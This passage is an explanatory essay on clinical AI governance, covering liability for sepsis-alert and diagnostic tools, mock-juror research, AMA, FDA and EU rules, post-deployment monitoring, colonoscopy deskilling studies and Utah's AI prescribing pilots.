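2. As the machine improves, paying a doctor to diagnose as well becomes harder to justify.
3. Future machines learn mostly from diagnoses that earlier machines made.
4. Doctors can no longer easily check or understand those diagnoses, so quality may fall without anyone noticing.

They therefore recommend changing the law so that doctors continue to take a meaningful part in diagnosis.

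The first step depends on what "better" means. If it means that patients like the doctor's own have done better with the machine in trials, bodies such as NICE would probably recommend it before long, and Berz would reach much the same conclusion. If it means only that the machine answers more test cases correctly, Berz's argument is stronger, because correct answers may not improve patients' health. A patient who sues must also show that she herself would have been better off.

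Justia Verdict's *The Physician's Conundrum* points out that if a tool became the standard of care, doctors might feel compelled to follow it even when they disagreed. It recommends that clinical trials prove a tool's benefit before anyone treats it as the standard, which would at least give doctors a good reason to follow it.

### Proving that the mistake caused the harm

Under English law, a claimant must show that the mistake more likely than not caused the harm, so a claim can fail even if the mistake is obvious. Suppose ten septic patients get antibiotics late because staff ignored the alerts, and five of them die or suffer organ failure. If only three would have done so with prompt treatment, the delay harmed two of the five. Nobody can tell which two, so each of the five can show only a 40% chance that the delay was responsible, and on the statistics alone all five claims would fail.

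If prompt treatment would have reduced the number harmed from five to two, the chance that the delay caused a given patient's harm would be 60% (3 ÷ 5), and all five might win, including the two who would have been harmed anyway. The chance is above half only if the delay more than doubles the risk. An English court considered a "doubling of the risk" test in a 2002 case about contraceptive pills, but judges have been reluctant to rely on statistics alone. Berz suggests that if proof is routinely impossible, legislators might consider no-fault compensation, or liability in proportion to each party's contribution to the risk.

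Missing records can also affect the result. In *Keefe*, an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements, so the court took a more favourable view of the claimant's evidence. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, the court refused to do the same over a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz thinks the same reasoning could apply to AI, making it harder for a hospital to defend itself if it had a duty to save a tool's outputs but deleted them.

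### What has reached the courts

These cases are all about older problems, and Berz cites no English decision about a doctor who followed or ignored an AI's prediction. Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, calls liability for AI "still murky territory" in *How to adopt AI responsibly in your clinical practice*.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't held liable, because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts follow this reasoning, developers could avoid much of the risk by adding a sentence to their contracts, even if doctors had no practical way to check the software. But Hilbert, speaking about AI in general, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are finding companies responsible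 for what their AI systems do.

The lawsuit over nH Predict concerns what an insurer promised its customers, so it won't settle what a doctor owes a patient. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School described several obstacles for patients in comments to the Guardian, reproduced by Patient Safety Learning. Patients may not be able to find out how the software works, propose a reasonable alternative design or prove that the AI caused the harm. The hospital and the developer may also blame each other, or may already have agreed by contract which of them will pay.

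### How jurors judge a doctor who overruled the tool

Because there are so few real verdicts, researchers have run experiments. In one, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had overruled an AI flag that turned out to be correct. About 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice.

If half of the jurors judged each version, the gap of 22 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The second reading did not help the patient, since the radiologist still missed the abnormality, but it was evidence of care. This gives hospitals another reason to have the clinician read a scan before seeing the tool's output and then look again if the two disagree, and a reason to record both readings.

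Even after two readings, more than half of the jurors found a breach. These percentages don't predict how often radiologists would lose, because the mock jurors read only a short summary, while real jurors would hear expert witnesses and discuss the case, and many claims settle before trial. But the results suggest that doctors have reason to worry about overruling a tool.

Verdicts like these would strengthen a doctor's incentive to treat after every alert. Suppose she is confident that 100 alerts are false, and she is right about 95. If she overrules all 100, she spares 95 patients needless antibiotics and delays treatment for five. This may be better for the patients as a group, depending on how harmful the antibiotics and the delays are. But it exposes her to five possible claims, while treating all 100 would probably expose her to hardly any.

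Telling jurors how often the tool is wrong could reduce this incentive. A juror who knows that seven in ten of the surgical ward's alerts are false may see the overruled alert as one of many that a careful doctor has to dismiss, but a juror who hears only that "the computer warned her" probably won't. The hospital should therefore keep figures on false alarms where its lawyers can find them.

### What US doctors and regulators propose

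The earlier of the AMA's two October 2026 frameworks, published on 13 October, covers AI agents that perform clinical functions. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it assigns accountability based on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. These criteria are close to the control and knowledge conditions for moral responsibility, so the framework is a good starting point for a hospital, though it is not binding.

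On 29 October the AMA followed with a framework on liability. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework gives physicians, developers and health organisations separate responsibilities, and that the AMA argues physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when so much is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover another's legal costs. A hospital that signs one in the vendor's favour may end up paying for the vendor's mistakes.

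In November the AMA's delegates went further and called for new laws. They want to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient, and to make hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harm from AI they require physicians to use. They also want to protect physicians who choose not to use a tool or decline its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

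Making whoever requires a tool responsible for it is a good idea, because a hospital would think harder about ordering nurses to take blood after every alert if it had to answer for the results. But the two protections for physicians could together go too far. Protecting a doctor from lawsuits whether she follows an alert or ignores it would remove the legal pressure to follow it blindly, but also any legal reason to think about it. The law could avoid this by protecting only doctors who examined the patient and recorded a reason. The AMA wants others to carry more of the risk, as expected of a group that represents physicians. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance, and that the device makers' trade group opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

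*When physicians and AI work together, who is accountable? (2026)*, published in Nature on 28 July, proposes a staging system based on how large a role AI plays in a patient's care. The idea fits well with Liu and Liu's levels of autonomy. If the software only displays blood pressure trends, the doctor who misreads them should normally answer for the error. If it adjusts insulin doses by itself, the developer and the hospital that let it do so should answer for much more. However, a tool's official role can differ from its real one. A sepsis alert is officially only advice, but if nurses believe they must obey it, the hospital should answer for it as if it were an order.

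The FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support doesn't cover who pays for harm, but it affects what people expect of clinicians. Some decision support software is exempt from US device regulation, but only if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. If she can't do this in practice, neither the regulator nor the clinician provides an effective check on exempt software. A patient's lawyer may then ask why she didn't review the advice, as the law assumed she could. The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, but this wouldn't cover software that doesn't count as a device.

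State law is moving toward protecting clinicians' judgement. In 2026, California enacted a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI, according to KFF. A nurse in Melissa Beebe's position might have a legal reason, as well as a clinical one, to object to a protocol she believed she had to follow.

### New rules in the European Union

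The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the companies that provide a high-risk system and the organisations that use it. Medical devices count as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them before sale, which includes most diagnostic AI. A hospital must give overseers enough authority, follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) explains that a hospital that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and the authorities. The hospital must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but it should keep them for much longer because patients often have years to bring a claim.

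The Act became law in August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. Under the original timetable, the high-risk rules would apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027. The European Commission has proposed postponing this to as late as August 2028, so a hospital should check which date applies to its tool.

A breach of the Act doesn't automatically entitle a patient to compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in such cases, but it has since withdrawn the proposal. The new Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. It makes several changes that matter for prediction tools:

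- Software, including AI, explicitly counts as a product.
- The manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it wasn't careless.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.
- The manufacturer can't use a contract to escape its liability to the injured person.

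Under the last rule, a licence agreement like the one in Alabama wouldn't protect an EU manufacturer from a claim under the directive. But a wrong prediction isn't necessarily a defect. If a company truthfully says its model catches 80% of sepsis cases, a patient in the other 20% can't prove a defect just by showing that the model missed her. The family of the 71-year-old would have no claim against the developer, because the alert was right.

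Under the directive, an organisation that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can count as its manufacturer. A hospital that retrains a sepsis model on its own patients' data should therefore agree in writing with the developer on who controls the retraining and who answers for the result.

### A sample allocation for the sepsis tool

The surgical ward's hospital could settle the following with the developer and its own staff before the tool goes live. It can't override the law or limit what a patient may claim, but it gives each party duties that it can actually carry out:

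| What went wrong | Who answers | What they agreed to do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses far more cases than its maker reported, or gets worse after an update | Developer | Publish accuracy by patient group, using only scores from before treatment; announce and test every update |
| A blood result reaches the model late or in the wrong field | Hospital, unless the developer's software caused the fault | Test the data links before the launch and after each change |
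| The ward gets more alerts than its staff can answer | Hospital | Choose the threshold and the staffing together |
| Staff don't know that the tool is unreliable for some patients | Developer if it gave no warning; hospital if it didn't pass the warning on | List known weaknesses on one page and train staff to recognise them |
| The protocol requires a treatment that harms the patient | Hospital | Let staff depart from the protocol without a penalty |
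| A doctor dismisses an alert without considering the patient, or follows it despite an obvious danger | Doctor, and the hospital too if it gave her no time to check | Assess the patient, use what the software doesn't know, and note the reason in a line |
| Everyone did what they had agreed, and the patient still came to harm | Nobody is to blame; the hospital explains what happened | Tell the family promptly and help them find out whether they can claim compensation |

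The contract should not make the hospital pay for harm caused by defects in the developer's tool, and it should require the developer to carry enough insurance to cover that harm. The hospital should also offer to handle any complaint or claim first and recover the developer's share afterwards. Otherwise a family may spend years finding out whether to sue the hospital or the developer.

In the 71-year-old's case, the investigators would start with the log and the notes. The doctor wrote down why she was waiting to treat the patient and when she would return. If the doctor came back after an hour and the normal results misled her, she made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. If she never came back because the hospital had her covering three wards, the hospital should answer for the delay. And if the score was 46 instead of 80 because a blood result got stuck between the laboratory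 and the model, the investigators should find out who was supposed to test that link.

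## Monitoring a tool and withdrawing it

The link between the laboratory and the sepsis model can pass its test before the launch and still fail a year later, for example when the laboratory renames a blood test. The model would then treat that result as missing, and scores might fall although nobody had touched the software. New patients, treatments, devices and coding systems can also change how a model behaves, as *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out. The surgical ward could divide up the watching like this:

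| What changes | Example | Measure that would show it | Who watches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | The ward starts taking emergency operations | Predicted and actual risk of sepsis, by age and type of operation | Data analyst, every quarter |
| Record-keeping | The laboratory renames a test | Share of scores with a missing or old input; alerts per 100 patients | Computing team, every day |
| Software | The vendor sends a new version | Both versions' scores for the same past patients | Data analyst, before each update |
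| Clinicians | Nurses look in less often on patients with low scores | Time to treatment for septic patients who triggered no alert | Senior nurse and lead doctor, every six months |

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital or one group of patients. It recommends setting the criteria for an update in advance, documenting who approved the update and keeping the ability to go back to the old version. If the software runs on the vendor's computers, the hospital will need a contract that gives it the right to go back.

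### Measuring accuracy once staff respond to alerts

Once staff act on the alerts, a correct alert can look false because early antibiotics may have prevented the sepsis. If the hospital defines sepsis partly by what clinicians order, as Epic does, a false alert can also look correct. An alert can prompt cultures and antibiotics for a patient who is getting worse because of a bleed, and the hospital will then count her as septic.

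Suppose antibiotics prevent sepsis in 8 of the 40 patients the ward's tool correctly flags, and 12 of the 95 false alarms are recorded as sepsis, partly because those patients got antibiotics they didn't need. The records will show 44 correct alerts out of 135, or 33%, when the true figure is 30%, so the tool will seem to have improved.

The cleanest solution is to hide the alerts for a small random group of patients. This is easy to defend while nobody knows whether the tool helps, but much harder once a trial has shown that it does. Hiding alerts for a tenth of the ward's 1,000 patients a year would also leave only about five septic patients to study each year, so the ward would have to pool its data with other hospitals. Meanwhile, the ward can track measures that treatment affects less, such as missing inputs and the spread of patients' first scores. It can also have a doctor review a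 sample of cases without seeing the score.

### Colonoscopy without AI in Poland

A tool can also weaken the skills of the people who check it. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using software that marks polyps during colonoscopy. As part of a trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

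The study compared the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancer. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had practiced for nearly 28 years on average.

| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
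| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6 percentage points without AI (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. In the last two rows, detection was three points higher with the software than without it, but the doctors had done at least as well before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suspect that randomised trials may have overstated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors it had already affected.

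Other things changed at the same time, though, and there was no comparison centre that continued without the software. In January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel screening programme, which allowed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795, so they may have seen different patients or worked faster. The researchers didn't know how long the doctors had spent looking. The later patients included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference.

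The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, 12 percentage points. This could be because its first three months were unusually good. The same could be true of the five female doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's rate fell by about three points.

If the software did cause the fall, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they had got used to its help. That is closer to the explanation Budzyń and colleagues offer than "loss of skill" is. People who have been doctors for 28 years probably don't forget what a polyp looks like in three months.

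### What later studies found

A Norwegian trial tested whether the effect lasts. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

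| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, so any harm may fade once the software is gone. But the trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

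The two studies may also conflict less than they seem, because they counted different things. The Norwegian measure left out polyps under 5 mm. The Polish doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy in both periods. They may have missed mainly small adenomas, although there were too few advanced ones to be sure.

Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that detection without the software did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. A review from October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. One study is too little to show that AI generally erodes doctors' skills, but it is enough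 to justify checking for deskilling.

### A check that depends on the fading skill

Loss of skill can cancel out the benefit of having a clinician check a tool's answers. Suppose a tool is wrong for 20% of patients, and a clinician overrides 5% of its right answers, which adds four errors per 100 patients. If she corrects 40% of its wrong answers, she removes eight errors. If that share falls to 20%, she removes only four, and her review no longer reduces the total number of errors, though the hospital's records would still show a doctor reviewing every case.

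AMA policy, which Tyroch reprints in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), defines the "qualified human" who should be able to override AI as a licensed physician with the training to provide the same service without it. A physician with that training may no longer be able to provide the service unaided, so a department should measure how well its staff perform without a tool before introducing it and every few months afterward.

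Regular work without the tool makes this possible, but it may not preserve the skill. The Polish doctors did 47% of their later colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate still fell. Telling each doctor her unaided rate might help more, since she would know if she was getting worse.

### How much monitoring hospitals do

Most US hospitals with predictive AI report some evaluation after installation, but that evaluation can be minimal. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) describes a survey in which about a quarter of hospitals were using AI imaging tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring.

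Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but no study reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. Yesil concludes that human oversight ends once the software goes live. That conclusion is too strong, because some hospitals may have had arrangements that the studies didn't mention. But if all 12 teams left such arrangements out, they probably didn't consider them very important.

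Monitoring can also measure the wrong thing. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a plan for monitoring AI that writes up consultations, tried with 20 clinicians over 8,527 visits. The plan tracked clinicians' burnout and the time they spent on notes, but not whether the notes were accurate. The paper's own system monitors an AI agent inside the patient record through clinicians' feedback, technical monitoring, cost tracking and controlled experiments. This shows that continuous monitoring is feasible, at least for a hospital with the staff to do it.

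Tools need the closest monitoring in the first year after authorisation. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The share of devices with a recall, 6%, will probably rise, because many of the 950 were still new. Someone at the hospital should be responsible for reading recall notices and checking whether they apply to the version in use.

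### Loosening oversight in Utah

Utah has let companies reduce doctors' checks in stages. In January 2026 it allowed Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions, with physicians reviewing the first 250 in each drug class before full automation, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). In April the state's medical licensing board sent a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension, as Cabrera reports in *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program* (2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state continued the pilot but removed two drugs from it.

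In October, Nolla Health went further and began using AI to issue new prescriptions for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the AI can choose from eight creams and gels, and that a physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews of its prescriptions. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews those for the next 400 after the AI has sent them. After that, HealthDay reports that a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month, but KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample.

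If a share p of prescriptions are wrong and a physician checks n of them, the chance of seeing at least one wrong prescription is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose Nolla eventually treats 200 patients a month, with one prescription each, so that a 10% sample contains 20:

| Wrong prescriptions | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | Sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Nearly 100% | 64% |
| 1% | 63% | 98% | 18% |
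| 0.1% | 10% | 33% | 2% |

If physicians find no errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without an error, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for a cream that can cause redness and peeling, but not for a drug that can cause a serious bleed.

The monthly sample is much weaker. Physicians would have to check about 480 prescriptions to have an 80% chance of noticing that the error rate had doubled from 2% to 4%. At 20 a month, this would take two years, but the pilot runs for one year, with a possible extension of two more. These figures assume that physicians recognise every error. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one error in the first 100 patients, at an error rate of 1%, falls from 63% to 39%.

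Patients have protections besides sampling. Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours and must also report how often its AI agrees with the physicians, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. Patients also have weekly check-ins, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that those who don't improve go to a clinician. These reports and check-ins could reveal harm that a small sample misses, but not harm to a patient who gives up on the app and never reports anything.

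Checking every prescription again after a software update would be sensible, because the first 500 results came from the old version. Two other companies with Utah pilots need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, which is safer than reducing it automatically once enough patients have used the tool.

### Should autonomous AI need a licence?

In JAMA in May 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed licensing clinical AI. A licence is attractive because regulators can limit it to certain tasks, require its renewal and suspend it. But an update can change software for every patient at once, a kind of sudden change that is rare in a doctor's abilities. A licence would therefore have to cover a particular version, and a company would have to be responsible for that version.

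Tyroch, a physician, had already asked the AMA in March to draft model laws against substituting AI for physicians in prescribing and against giving it an independent licence. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told the Los Angeles Times that AI shouldn't practise medicine alone and that he doesn't think it can meet the necessary standards. The AMA's October framework on AI agents is less absolute. As Kallur explains, under it AI should gain clinical authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance, and oversight can change with the evidence. That principle is compatible with something like a licence, provided that the licence can be revoked.

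### When to withdraw a tool

The stopping rules that the ward wrote before the launch should stay in force after the trial period. A tool in routine use needs a few more:

| What the hospital finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| More than 5% of scores lack an important input | Switches the tool off until someone has repaired the link |
| A new version does worse on past patients | Keeps or restores the old version |
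| The tool flags fewer than 8 of 12 septic patients in a quarter | Investigates at once, and withdraws the tool if a larger sample confirms the loss |
| Staff's unaided results have fallen | Starts practice and feedback, and keeps the tool only if patients are still better off with it |
| A good trial rules out a worthwhile benefit | Withdraws the tool, unless it saves staff time and patients do no worse |
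| The vendor won't disclose faults, or forbids the hospital to | Withdraws the tool |

The third rule requires an investigation before withdrawal because results from so few patients vary widely by chance. If the tool still catches 80% of septic patients, it has about a 7% chance of flagging fewer than 8 out of 12 in any quarter, and a 26% chance of doing so at least once in a year. A hospital that withdrew the tool each time would often do so when its performance had not changed. Such a mistake matters most if good trials have shown that the tool saves lives. If nobody has shown any benefit, the hospital loses much less by withdrawing the tool mistakenly, and a fee for using it is no reason to delay.

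The ward should also be able to work without the tool at an hour's notice, whether the hospital has withdrawn it or the computers have failed. The plan could be short:

- Nurses go back to a fixed round of observations, with a paper score and a clear rule for calling a doctor.
- The hospital adds staff for the first few weeks if the tool had been saving them time.
- Someone removes the tool's score from every protocol and target that mentions it.
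- Staff practise the plan for one shift every three months, with extra cover.
- The analyst keeps the old scores and logs, in case a patient later asks what happened.

If the tool isn't dangerous, the hospital can switch it off one ward at a time, in random order, and compare how patients do with and without it. A hospital that never ran a proper trial before adopting the tool may learn more about its benefit this way than it did from years of using it.
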